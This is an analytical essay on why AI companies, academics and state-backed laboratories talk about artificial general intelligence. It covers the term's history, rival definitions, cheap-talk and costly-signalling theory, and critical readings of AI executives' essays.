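# Why Companies, Academics and State-Backed Laboratories Talk About Artificial General Intelligence

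## What AGI means, who uses the term and what they may gain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. People usually contrast it with narrow AI, such as a chess program that may beat every human at chess but can do nothing else. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies behind the most capable AI models, say AGI is their goal. So does the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. University researchers write papers on how to define and measure AGI, and some governments fund laboratories that pursue it.

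Observers disagree about why companies, academics and state-backed laboratories talk about AGI. Some believe these groups sincerely think such machines are possible and want to build them. Others see the talk as marketing. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, dismisses AGI as "a very good marketing slogan" in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Her reason is based on psychology, not evidence about motives. She thinks general intelligence does not exist in people either, because different problems call for different abilities.

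### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. Gubrud was arguing for arms control, and he warned that self-replicating factories and "advanced artificial general intelligence" could set off an arms race too fast for anyone to stabilise. He meant AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can replace a person in almost any industrial or military task, whether or not it is conscious.

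The people who made the term common came to it separately. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher whose start-up Webmind had tried to train a sort of infant mind on the early internet, describes how he came to use it in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends for alternatives. He also wanted to avoid "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term, partly because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built good chess machines. Shane Legg, a former employee, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel used it although he was lukewarm about it. He dates the book to 2005, but other accounts imply 2007.

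The community around the book was small and had a poor reputation. Anyone who talked about thinking machines in the 1990s was considered "a nutcase", Goertzel told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Members saw themselves as returning to the field's original ambition after years of work on single tasks, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes them the same way to Scientific American. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a slight because it divided researchers into those working towards real intelligence and those supposedly wasting their time. Some of the work dismissed in this way, such as teaching computers to play games, later helped a good deal.

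Legg took the term into business when he founded DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Goertzel believes that it was the first mainstream company to talk about AGI. Legg recalls "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences" in those years in *Are you feeling it?*, a 2025 MIT Technology Review article by Will Douglas Heaven. The term cost the founders standing among academics, but it did not put off the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first big backers. Thiel had already heard about AGI from Goertzel, who did some work at Thiel's hedge fund, and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AGI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky reportedly introduced Thiel to DeepMind's founders.

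Google bought DeepMind in 2014, as 9to5Google notes. The following year Thiel and Elon Musk helped to set up OpenAI, and in April 2018 OpenAI wrote AGI into a public Charter. *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (The Next Web, 2018) described the organisation as "all-in on AGI". By late 2025 OpenAI was the most valuable private company in the world, at half a trillion dollars.

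### Three definitions that disagree

Legg told Heaven that he had no clear definition in mind when he proposed the name. He was thinking of AGI "more as a field of study, rather than an artifact". A book title didn't need a more precise meaning, but once companies promised to build AGI, people needed a definition to judge whether a company had built it.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". It does not specify whether that work includes plumbing and nursing, or whether a system that does a job better at ten times the cost counts as outperforming humans.

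*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI with "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Hendrycks and colleagues base their test on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. They divide intelligence into ten abilities, including knowledge, reasoning, several kinds of memory, vision and hearing, and weight each at 10%. A system that scores 100% is AGI. The score excludes physical skills and specialised professional know-how, and they warn that it does not directly predict how much work a system will automate.

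Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that the chatbots of that year had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Their definition required only generality. The chatbots could take on almost any topic, in dozens of languages, and could learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions. They also invented citations and got sums wrong, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig did not think these errors disqualified the chatbots, just as the ENIAC of 1945 was the first general-purpose electronic computer even though it was slow. Generality is separate from skill, and a system such as a pocket calculator can be superhuman at one task without being general at all.

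Now take GPT-4, the OpenAI model that paying users of ChatGPT had in 2023. For Agüera y Arcas and Norvig it belongs to the first generation of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues give it 27%. It earned 8 of the 10 points for general knowledge and none at all for on-the-spot reasoning, for storing new long-term memories, for vision or for hearing. It fails the Charter's test too, since GPT-4 plainly did not outperform people at most paid work. The argument is hardly about what GPT-4 could do. Both groups of authors describe a model that knew a great deal and had large gaps, and they differ over whether the gaps are disqualifying. (The same scoring gave GPT-5, released in 2025, 57%, still with zero for memory storage. Both models are now old.)

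A system could also meet the cognitive definition but not the economic one, or the reverse. Most well-educated adults could not do most skilled jobs without years of training, so a system might score 100% on the cognitive definition and still fall short of the Charter's economic one. A system that never stores a new memory can score at most 90%, but with good enough notes and software around it, it might still outperform people at most paid work.

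A speaker can also keep the word but change its definition. In the undated *Our vision for the future of AGI*, OpenAI describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. The field's goal has changed too. Early definitions often included physical tasks like making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Mitchell says that when robots kept struggling with doorknobs, AGI came to mean the ability to do cognitive tasks, and then the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

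In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tried to make this comparison systematic by testing the claim that today's systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held up only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under three other families of definition, and it could not be settled under the economic one without evidence that machines were replacing workers. Another position is that AGI is not a useful category, in which case the claim has no yes-or-no answer. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so the individual verdicts need independent checking, but the GPT-4 case also suggests that the answer depends on the definition.

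That paper's larger argument is that whoever defines AGI also determines when someone can announce that it has arrived. Such an announcement can change company valuations and trigger regulation. A contract clause, since dropped, also tied Microsoft's rights in OpenAI's technology to the arrival of AGI. Aguilera Briones therefore wants outsiders to audit both the definition and the financial interests of whoever proposes it, but accepts that someone with a financial interest may still be right.

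Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* makes the stronger claim that definitions mainly suit the economic arrangements of those who offer them, or the mystique of a fringe ideology. This is hard to reconcile with all three definitions above. The Charter's high bar is awkward for a company that wants to announce early that it has built AGI, but convenient for one that wants to keep raising money until it does. Since almost any definition can be explained by some profit motive, the definition alone is poor evidence of motive.

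### Who is speaking

Three groups use the term most, and company leaders are the most vocal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still states the company's mission in terms of AGI in *Our principles* (2026). But the term appears only twice there, compared with twelve times in OpenAI's Charter, and "superintelligence" (AI far beyond human ability in most fields) now appears beside it. In September 2026 OpenAI launched a model with talk that AGI had arrived or was imminent.

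Academics are a more mixed group. Some argue that AGI already exists by reasonable standards, as two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist do in a Nature commentary covered by Daily Nous in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Some treat it as a security problem, as Bengio does in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, written for a US policy forum. Others, like Gopnik, use the term mainly to object to it.

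State-backed laboratories are research institutes that a national or local government founds, funds or directs. One example is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, is also a professor at Peking University, so it is hard to tell whether he speaks for a state-backed laboratory or as an academic.

Overlap between universities, companies and nonprofits is common. *A Definition of AGI* lists authors from Berkeley, Oxford and Stanford alongside staff of companies and campaigning nonprofits. Honglak Lee appears under both the University of Michigan and LG AI Research, a corporate laboratory. Andy Zou has three affiliations: the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon University, and Gray Swan AI, a company he founded with two Carnegie Mellon professors. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, is listed under MIT. Job titles are a weak guide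 to incentives, because a professor with a company may gain from AGI talk as a chief executive does, and a company scientist may care more about what old university colleagues think than about the share price.

### What a speaker may gain

Each of the following could lead someone to talk about AGI:

- Raising capital: investors will put up with years of losses if they believe that the eventual product could do most of the world's work.
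- Recruiting: researchers with several offers may pick the employer with the grandest goal, or take less money to work on it.
- Selling products: customers may pay more for an ordinary chatbot if they see it as an early version of something much greater.
- Shaping regulation: lawmakers who think AGI is close may take advice from the firms that say they are building it, and may write rules that suit those firms.
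- National prestige: a government can point to an AGI programme as proof that the country leads in science, or soon will.
- Winning grants: when a funding agency favours AGI, applicants do better if they describe their existing work as a step towards it.
- Steering a research field: calling one approach the path to AGI draws students and money to it and makes rival approaches look minor.
- Belief: the speaker thinks that AGI is possible and matters enormously, and says so for that reason.

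The grant motive is older than the term AGI. John McCarthy and his colleagues introduced the name "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 application for research funding, when computers filled rooms. Heaven calls the choice "a canny spin". It may have been, but McCarthy then spent his career on the subject, so his interest was evidently real too.

People who talk about AGI may not intend the effects their talk has. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, claims in *The AGI Mythology* that the people most vocal about AGI's existential risks have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. Yudkowsky is a strong example, since Altman has credited him with doing more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Yet Yudkowsky wants an international ban, and his warnings seem to have had the opposite of their intended effect. His case supports AI Now's claim about effects,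 but it is also evidence against inferring motives from them.

### Strategic and sincere statements

A statement is strategic if the speaker would not make it, or would word it differently, without the gain it brings, such as investment, a grant or press coverage. A sincere research aim is a goal that the speaker holds and acts on even when stating it brings no gain.

People can choose their words strategically and still believe what they say. Goertzel believed in human-level AI both when his book was called "Real AI" and when he changed the title to avoid a row. Much AGI rhetoric probably combines sincere belief with strategic wording in the same way, but with far more money depending on the wording.

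Belief in AGI and the gains from it also reinforce each other. Somebody who sincerely thinks that AGI is achievable and very expensive has to raise a lot of money, and will give investors much the same pitch as a cynic would. OpenAI's Charter includes both a mission to benefit all of humanity and an expectation of "needing to marshal substantial resources" to fulfil it. Selection adds to the effect, because investors prefer founders who seem convinced, believers apply for the jobs, and people who think the idea is silly tend to work elsewhere. People also find it comfortable to believe something that earns them money, so a person can begin with a hunch about AGI and, after ten years of salary and applause, become sincerely certain of it.

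Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and formerly its chief scientist, is said to have led staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!". He spent his career building the foundations of a technology that came to frighten him, and in 2024 he left to co-found Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to make such systems safe. When Heaven asked why he had turned to safety, he said he was acting out of self-interest, since a rogue superintelligence would be bad for him too. Fear, ambition and his new company all give him reasons to talk about AGI, and interviews can't show how much each one matters.

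Whether a statement about AGI is sincere or strategic is usually a question of degree, and it helps to judge each part of the statement separately. Suppose a chief executive says that the company is building AGI, that AGI will arrive within three years, and that it will cure most diseases. Without a funding round coming up, the executive might still state the same aim, but change the date to "some day" and not mention the cures. Neither "hype" nor "sincere" would then describe the whole statement, because the aim would be sincere while the date and the cures would owe something to the funding round.

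Nobody can know what people would have said about AGI if there had been no money in it, but an outsider can look for times when talking about it brought little gain or hurt the speaker's reputation. People who spoke of AGI in the 1990s lost other people's respect and got little in return, which is decent evidence that they meant it. Their example is much weaker evidence about those who adopted the term after it became valuable. Legg used the term when it drew eye-rolling and is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. His belief clearly came before the rewards, but it is harder to know what he would say today without them.

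## Theory: when a stated goal tells you anything about a motive

Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1970s. One person knows something that another doesn't, such as how sound a business is, and gains if the other believes a flattering version. The listener has to decide how much to believe. A laboratory's reason for talking about AGI is hidden information too, though the speaker may not fully know it either.

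### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy for the speaker to make when it is false as when it is true. It can still be informative. If a friend tells you which train to catch, you can rely on it because you both want you to arrive. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the interests of speaker and listener only partly agree, the speaker reveals only a rough range in which the truth lies, and that talk is more informative the closer their interests are.

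*Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024) works through the standard case, which can easily be applied to a laboratory and an investor. Suppose that the true promise of a research programme lies between 0 (hopeless) and 1 (certain to work), with every value equally likely. The investor wants to estimate it accurately, and the laboratory wants her estimate to be 0.1 too high. She can't trust an exact figure, because the laboratory would inflate it, but she can trust a cruder message. The laboratory can say "weak" if the true value is below 0.3 and "strong" if it is above, and the investor then assumes the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. A laboratory at exactly 0.3 would like her to think 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it has no preference between the two words. Every laboratory below 0.3 prefers "weak" and every one above it prefers "strong", so none has a reason to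 lie. If the laboratory wants her estimate to be only 0.01 too high, up to seven such ranges can work. If it wants her estimate to be 0.25 or more too high, no message is credible and the investor should ignore what the laboratory says.

Raising money for AGI is often closer to a worse case, in which the speaker wants the same answer whatever the truth is. Wolitzky notes that talk conveys nothing if the listener can only say yes or no and the speaker always wants a yes. An investor who likes AGI then learns about as much from "we are building AGI" as from "please fund us".

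Comparisons can be more informative. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, wants to sell one, and doesn't care which. The buyer can trust the seller about which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from a half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that will be funded either way has little reason to lie about which of two research directions it thinks is better. Its choice between its own projects may be better evidence of its beliefs than its mission statement.

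Lying often has consequences for the speaker. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a scale and claims that the speaker can withhold but not fake at the other. A false claim in a share prospectus can lead to a lawsuit, so AI washing (claiming more AI ability or activity than a firm has) is riskier there than on a podcast. A claim about a goal is safer in both places, because it would be very hard to prove in court that a chief executive never hoped to build AGI.

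Claims that anyone can freely make can also become less informative over time. MIT IDE's *Can Costly Signals Fix Hiring* describes online freelance platforms that let workers state how many hours a week they were available. At first this was useful, and workers who claimed more time got more invitations and were more likely to sign contracts. Eventually 88.6% of workers claimed 30 hours or more regardless of how busy they were, and they accepted invitations barely more often than those who claimed less. The term "AGI" may also have become less informative once using it attracted money instead of scorn.

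### Costly signals

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how employers can judge applicants who have little reason to describe themselves honestly. In his example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value, another produces 2, and employers can't tell them apart. Education doesn't increase what either group produces, but *y* units of it cost the less productive workers *y*, in effort as well as money, and the more productive workers only *y*/2.

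Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he is better off taking the wage of 1 without it. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he gets the education. The employers' guess about who is productive is therefore correct, as it would be for any threshold between 1 and 2. Everyone would get the education if the threshold were below 1, and no one would if it were above 2.

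Education works as a signal because it costs one group more than another. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it, however high the cost. A costly signal of a sincere research aim must therefore cost an insincere laboratory more than a sincere one. A billion-dollar data centre doesn't meet this condition if the firm can earn the money back by selling chatbots, whatever it thinks of AGI.

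Spence adds that people who send a signal need not think of themselves as signalling. DeepMind's founders presumably weren't trying to prove their sincerity when they put up with academics' eye-rolling, but a cynic would have had to put up with the same treatment without the satisfaction of working on something he believed in.

### Four kinds of costly signal

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI. (Toner also sat on OpenAI's board at the time.) It defines costly signals as statements or acts that leave the sender worse off if it backs down, and takes four kinds from research on how states threaten and reassure each other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) sorts the same four by when the sender bears the loss and whether that loss depends on what it does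 later.

A sender *ties its hands* by making a promise that brings a penalty, usually a damaged reputation, only if the sender breaks it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this when it published safety commitments, but it later amended a core safety principle as competition grew. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says in *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used as marketing. But a sincere company under pressure from rivals might have done the same, so the change is weak evidence about what Anthropic believed when it made the promise. It does suggest that Anthropic could bear the penalty for changing course. A promise to build AGI by some date is an even weaker commitment, because the speaker can change the definition of AGI.

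*Sunk costs* are costs the sender pays upfront and can't recover, whatever it does next. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. According to University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic did not intend to release the model publicly because of its cybersecurity abilities, and gave access only to selected partners. Anthropic couldn't recover the work that went into the report, whatever it did with the model. But a company that merely wanted to look powerful and careful could have produced the same report, since calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising for the next one.

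The sender also bears *installment costs* whatever it does, but it bears them later. CSET's example is Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says this lost the company the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. But the loss is evidence of motive only as far as Anthropic expected it. Few people foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be when it appeared in November 2022, so Anthropic may have expected to lose much less by waiting than it did.

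A sender pays *reducible costs* up front and can earn them back later, depending on how it behaves. One of CSET's examples is investment in interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. A laboratory that goes on to build very powerful systems will need such tools and recover the expense. One that plans to stop at chatbots will recover less, so the net cost is higher for an insincere laboratory, as Spence requires. The difference shrinks if the same tools also help to fix ordinary chatbots or attract good researchers.

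Patell and Guest doubt that sunk and installment costs work when the stakes are very high. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government gains even more than a restrained one from being believed, so it would incur the same costs and wait. A company that wants to be known for AGI to raise money might likewise match whatever a believer spends, up to the value of the funding. The argument is somewhat weaker for companies, because believers also value the research their spending produces and cynics don't.

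Two of their other worries apply to laboratories almost unchanged. Penalties that look serious now may seem trivial to anyone who expects to gain enormous power or wealth, so the more a company believes its own forecasts about AGI, the less it should fear damage to its reputation. Intentions and leaders also change. An expensive act by a laboratory's founders in 2015 is evidence about those founders at the time, and some of them may have left since.

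### A worked example in probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. Take a laboratory that is equally likely to be sincere or strategic about AGI, and suppose that a sincere laboratory would say "our goal is AGI" with probability 0.95 and a strategic one with probability 0.90. (All the probabilities here are invented.) Once it has said so, the probability that it is sincere is

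(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The statement has raised the probability that the laboratory is sincere from 50% to about 51%. Suppose the laboratory instead turns down a profitable contract that would have pulled its researchers away from AGI. If a sincere laboratory would do this with probability 0.6 and a strategic one with probability 0.1, the same calculation gives 0.6 / 0.7, or about 86%. Turning down the contract is far better evidence than the statement, even though a sincere laboratory is less likely to do it. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities, which is 6 for the refusal and barely more than 1 for the statement.

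Ten independent statements of this kind would raise an estimate of 50% to about 63%, but a company that has said something once will usually say it again, so nine repetitions add almost no evidence to the first statement. The result also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 20% would reach 60% after the costly act.

The 86% depends mostly on the 0.1, which is the number outsiders know least about. If strategic laboratories would turn down the contract with probability 0.3, the answer falls to 67%, and at 0.5 it is 55%. Real disputes are often about this number. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* addresses the cynics' question of why Anthropic released Fable, a related model, if Mythos was so dangerous, and concludes that the company's actions were quite understandable. A cynic who thinks a purely commercial company would often hold back a model for the publicity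 learns little from Anthropic holding back Mythos, while someone who thinks such a company would rarely give up the sales learns a lot.

Researchers could improve these numbers by counting how often sincere and insincere companies made similar statements or sacrifices in past cases where the truth later came out, for instance through court documents. But there are few leading AI laboratories, and the cases that reach court are hardly typical. Spence's employers eventually see how well each worker performs and correct their guesses. Outsiders seldom get such feedback about a founder's motives, so the probabilities will be mostly judgement. The calculation also treats each laboratory as either sincere or strategic, when most are probably some of both. It is still useful because it makes people estimate how likely an insincere laboratory would be to do the same thing, a question they easily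 skip when an act impresses them.

### Promises that change what happens

The economists' models treat a statement as evidence about something that is already true. Sociologists of expectations are more interested in its effects. In *Promising technology*, Van Lente (1993) argued that promises turn into requirements, using the worldwide race for high-definition television as an example. Someone promises a technology in general terms, interested funders and users ask for something more specific, and the promiser then has to deliver it. Good results bring more support, but after bad ones the promiser revises the promise or loses backers, and the cycle starts again.

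The cycle might begin when a laboratory announces that it will build AGI. Investors pay for computers, researchers who want to work on AGI apply for jobs, and investors in rival firms ask why those firms have no AGI programme. The laboratory now has money and staff that make it more likely to succeed, and backers who will complain if it changes course. This can all happen even if the chief executive never believed the announcement.

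*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) is a standard reference for this view. An earlier article, *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), holds that expectations matter most before a technology reaches the market, when nobody can yet show that it is useful but investors have to keep paying. Promises can also be gloomy. *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* (Audétat, 2022) examines why pessimistic stories about AI have spread so well. Yudkowsky's warnings, which seem to have backfired, fit this account better than they fit signalling models.

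This account has limits, since money can't make an impossible machine possible, and a promise that draws investment into the wrong approach may delay the result. It also doesn't establish the speaker's motive. If AGI talk attracts money whether or not the speaker is sincere, the fact that it attracted money isn't evidence that the speaker was seeking it.

A related idea is the sociotechnical imaginary, a shared and publicly performed vision of a desirable future that people expect to reach through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced it in 2009 to compare how the United States and South Korea had pictured nuclear power, and researchers have since applied it to companies. An imaginary is broader than a promise because it includes a view of how people ought to live and who should be in charge. Once institutions have repeated it long enough, one possible future can start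 to look like the only one. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026), a study of two chief executives' essays, accepts that such writing may be rational signalling but argues that it also helps to create the authority the executives claim. On this view, a chief executive may repeat the vision because everyone in that position does, without having decided to persuade anyone.

### Selection and motivated belief

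Leaders can also become sincere for reasons that have little to do with the evidence for AGI. Rosenstock (2023) points out in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that signals can get their meaning from selection as well as from deliberate choice, because behaviour that brings rewards tends to survive. Rosenstock also warns that if we treat every signal as intentional, we will take every misleading one for a lie.

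Suppose that 100 people want to start AI companies and 20 of them firmly believe that they can build AGI. Investors like conviction, so they fund half of the believers and a tenth of the others. That gives 10 believers and 8 others, so believers are a fifth of the applicants but more than half of the funded founders. This can happen even if nobody lies or changes their mind. Hiring can then favor believers among the staff in the same way. But investors can only see how confident founders appear, so some of the 8 may be faking belief.

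Motivated belief can change people's views after they enter the field. The evidence about AGI is open to interpretation and the definition is flexible, so somebody with shares in a laboratory can interpret each new result as progress towards AGI without lying. Costly signals do little to reveal this bias, because a founder who has talked himself into believing in AGI will make the same sacrifices as one who believed in it all along, and his private emails will match his speeches. Both founders are sincere, but their sincerity is very weak evidence about whether AGI is close.

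### What each account predicts

These accounts can all be partly true of the same laboratory, but they lead us to expect different things.

| Account | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Strategic talk | Speakers change their claims to suit the audience and the gain on offer, and say something different in private. |
| Sincere research aim | The laboratory keeps paying for AGI work when nobody is watching and when the work hurts its business. |
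| Sociology of expectations | Promises bring in money, staff and binding milestones to the same extent whether the speaker is sincere or cynical. |
| Selection | Leaders believed in AGI before they had a stake in it. As funding grows, the mix of people changes more than any one person's views. |
| Motivated belief | The same person becomes more confident after gaining a stake, in private as well as in public, without new evidence to justify it. |

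Some of these predictions are hard to test. To tell selection from motivated belief, an outsider needs to know what people thought before they joined a laboratory, and few people wrote that down. A rougher test is whether former employees who sell their shares still expect AGI by the same date. If they do, money was probably not what kept them confident, although pride could be.

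## Public statements: close readings of what company leaders write and say

Company leaders discuss AGI in essays, interviews and press briefings, so anyone can study what they say. Almost all of it is what economists call cheap talk. The wording can still be informative if it changes with the audience, or if leaders keep using a phrase when a different one would benefit them more.

### Two essays from autumn 2024

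Sam Altman published *The Intelligence Age*, an essay of about a thousand words, on his own website on 23 September 2024. Morris (2024) highlighted its boldest forecast in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days' away*, and VentureBeat also quoted Altman's hedge that "it may take longer, but I'm confident we'll get there". Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, published that October and about ten times as long, imagined the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, with most diseases defeated, billions of people lifted out of poverty and liberal democracy renewed.

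In February 2026 Barkett, a researcher at Columbia University, compared the two essays using critical discourse analysis, a form of close reading that focuses on how an author's wording builds authority and what the author leaves out. Barkett read each essay separately, then looked for features they shared despite their differences in length and style, and found four.

One is *self-exemption*, in which a writer distances himself from hype and then engages in it. Amodei writes that he is often turned off by leaders who talk about the post-AGI world "like a prophet leading their people to salvation", then goes on to predict a doubled human lifespan. Barkett cites Altman's admission that AI "will not be an entirely positive story" as a parallel, but it is a poor match because Altman admits a risk there without distancing himself from hype.

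*Teleological naturalization* means presenting AGI as the next stage of history rather than as the result of choices by particular companies and investors. The term describes Altman's writing better than Amodei's. Altman writes that "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will", and reduces decades of disputed research to "deep learning worked". Amodei says of democracy and the rule of law that "this is where humanity was already headed", but in the same sentence he calls this a statistical tendency if not an inevitable one, and he has already warned that the good future will take a huge amount of effort.

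With *qualified acknowledgment*, the writer admits a problem and quickly explains why it will be overcome. On jobs, Altman has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do". Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of experiments on living cells, and then guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. Barkett rightly points out that these numbers look calculated although no model produces the range, and that Amodei is open to anything from a tenfold speed-up to a thousand years of progress in a decade. Amodei does, however, use his limits to reject the idea that AI would transform the world overnight. He also says, without offering a solution, that today's economic system will eventually stop making sense and that nobody has yet worked out what should replace it.

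The last is *implicit indispensability*. The writer describes a future that nobody can reach without firms like his, and does not mention his firm's commercial interest in it. Both men use a "we" that could mean humanity or the company. Altman writes that "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into chips, and Amodei ends with the chance "to play some small role in making it real".

Barkett claims that neither essay mentions the commercial dynamics behind the technology. This is wrong about Amodei, who says near the start that "powerful market forces" drive AI development. He also says that it is bad for your soul to spend too much time "talking your book", which is traders' slang for praising your own investments. The mistake matters because the charge of implicit indispensability depends on silence about business. (There are smaller slips too. Barkett counts two mentions of Anthropic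 when there are at least three, and puts "quasi-religious" in quotation marks where Amodei wrote "essentially religious terms".)

Barkett infers from the four shared moves that the leaders' writing reflects their position as well as their personality. OpenAI and Anthropic compete and have reasons to sound different, so if their leaders write in the same way, running such a firm probably encourages it. Barkett accepts that imitation or coordination may explain part of the similarity. Another possible explanation is that Amodei used to work at OpenAI and published second. Optimistic essays about any new technology may also well have these features.

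The study can't separate these possibilities because it has two texts, one reader and no comparison group. A better test would give several readers the same written criteria and a set of unsigned essays, including some by fusion entrepreneurs and by AI professors who own no shares. If the professors made the four moves just as often, the cause would be the genre. Barkett answers that no other firm combines the same safety talk, technical lead and grand claims, but then it is hard to see what evidence could count against the theory. Barkett also acknowledges not measuring how readers responded, so the study describes an attempt to gain authority but can't show whether it worked.

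None of this reveals much about motive, and Barkett says the moves aren't evidence of bad faith. The head of an AI company might write either essay, whether as a true believer or a careful cynic.

The choice of texts also matters. Barkett's pair leaves out *The Adolescence of Technology*, a sequel about the dangers of AI that Amodei published in January 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote it to jar people, because he thinks governments, companies and the public vastly underestimate what could go wrong. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found it "entirely consistent with his previous statements and work". That counts slightly in favour of sincerity, since a purely strategic speaker should change his message as his incentives change. It isn't stronger evidence because hopeful and fearful messages both suit a company that sells powerful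 models and markets itself as cautious.

### Promises that are hard to check

By early 2025, many researchers suspected that AGI forecasts were marketing spin. That March, Fortune (2025) reported that such forecasts helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, theorised that they do this through *deep hype*, the promise to transform civilisation at some vague later date. Almost nobody can check such a promise now, so it can hold attention and money for much longer than ordinary hype, which promises something soon and collapses if it doesn't arrive.

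On this account, uncertainty helps AGI's promoters. Nobody knows exactly what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will come, what it will be worth, or how it will affect government, the economy, international power, ethics and human survival. Promoters fill these gaps with what Belsunces Gonçalves calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined machines that people take seriously because scientists and companies describe them. The fictions attract investment, which makes them more believable and so attracts more investment. Vagueness also helps a promise survive disappointment, because the backers of a general technology can change what it is for. A narrowly defined product such as insulin is unlikely to recover if it fails.

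Venture capital suits such promises because funds bet on companies that make no profit yet but might grow enormously. In an invented example, a fund can put $100 million into a company with a 90% chance of returning $200 million, or into one with a 2% chance of returning $20 billion. The first investment is worth $180 million on average and the second $400 million. If the second company's founder can persuade the fund that the chance is really 4%, the investment looks worth $800 million, and the fund may not find out for ten years whether the founder was right.

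The evidence for the theory consists of selected statements and documents from AGI's promoters, along with OpenAI's record-breaking fundraising. These examples illustrate the theory but hardly test it. The strongest objection to the theory is that honest long-term research looks much the same from outside. A sincere fusion scientist also can't give a firm date and needs investors who can wait.

Some of the promises can also now be checked. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems and working alone on tasks that take weeks. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, has helped to improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. The description of AGI as lacking "technical feasibility" is therefore much less convincing now. The point about incentives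 is still persuasive, since investors do reward enormous, distant promises.

### AGI as a cover for other aims

In Tech Policy Press in June 2025, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna called AGI claims "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". They argue that if people believe a machine will soon solve every problem, leaders can neglect the problems of today, take public money and avoid regulation. They also say that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the US House of Representatives had just passed.

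Their clearest example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about AI's emissions on the grounds that AGI would fix the climate. He was using a future technology to excuse present harm. Other examples fit less well. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, suggested that AI could help with traffic and homelessness, but that claim doesn't depend on AGI. The investor Marc Andreessen said publicly that AI would "crash wages" on the way to very cheap goods for everyone, so he doesn't seem to be hiding what AI may do to workers.

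The quotations show that people can use AGI as an excuse. To show that a speaker began talking about AGI for that purpose, Bender and Hanna would need more evidence, such as a record of the speaker seeking lighter regulation before citing AGI as an argument for it.

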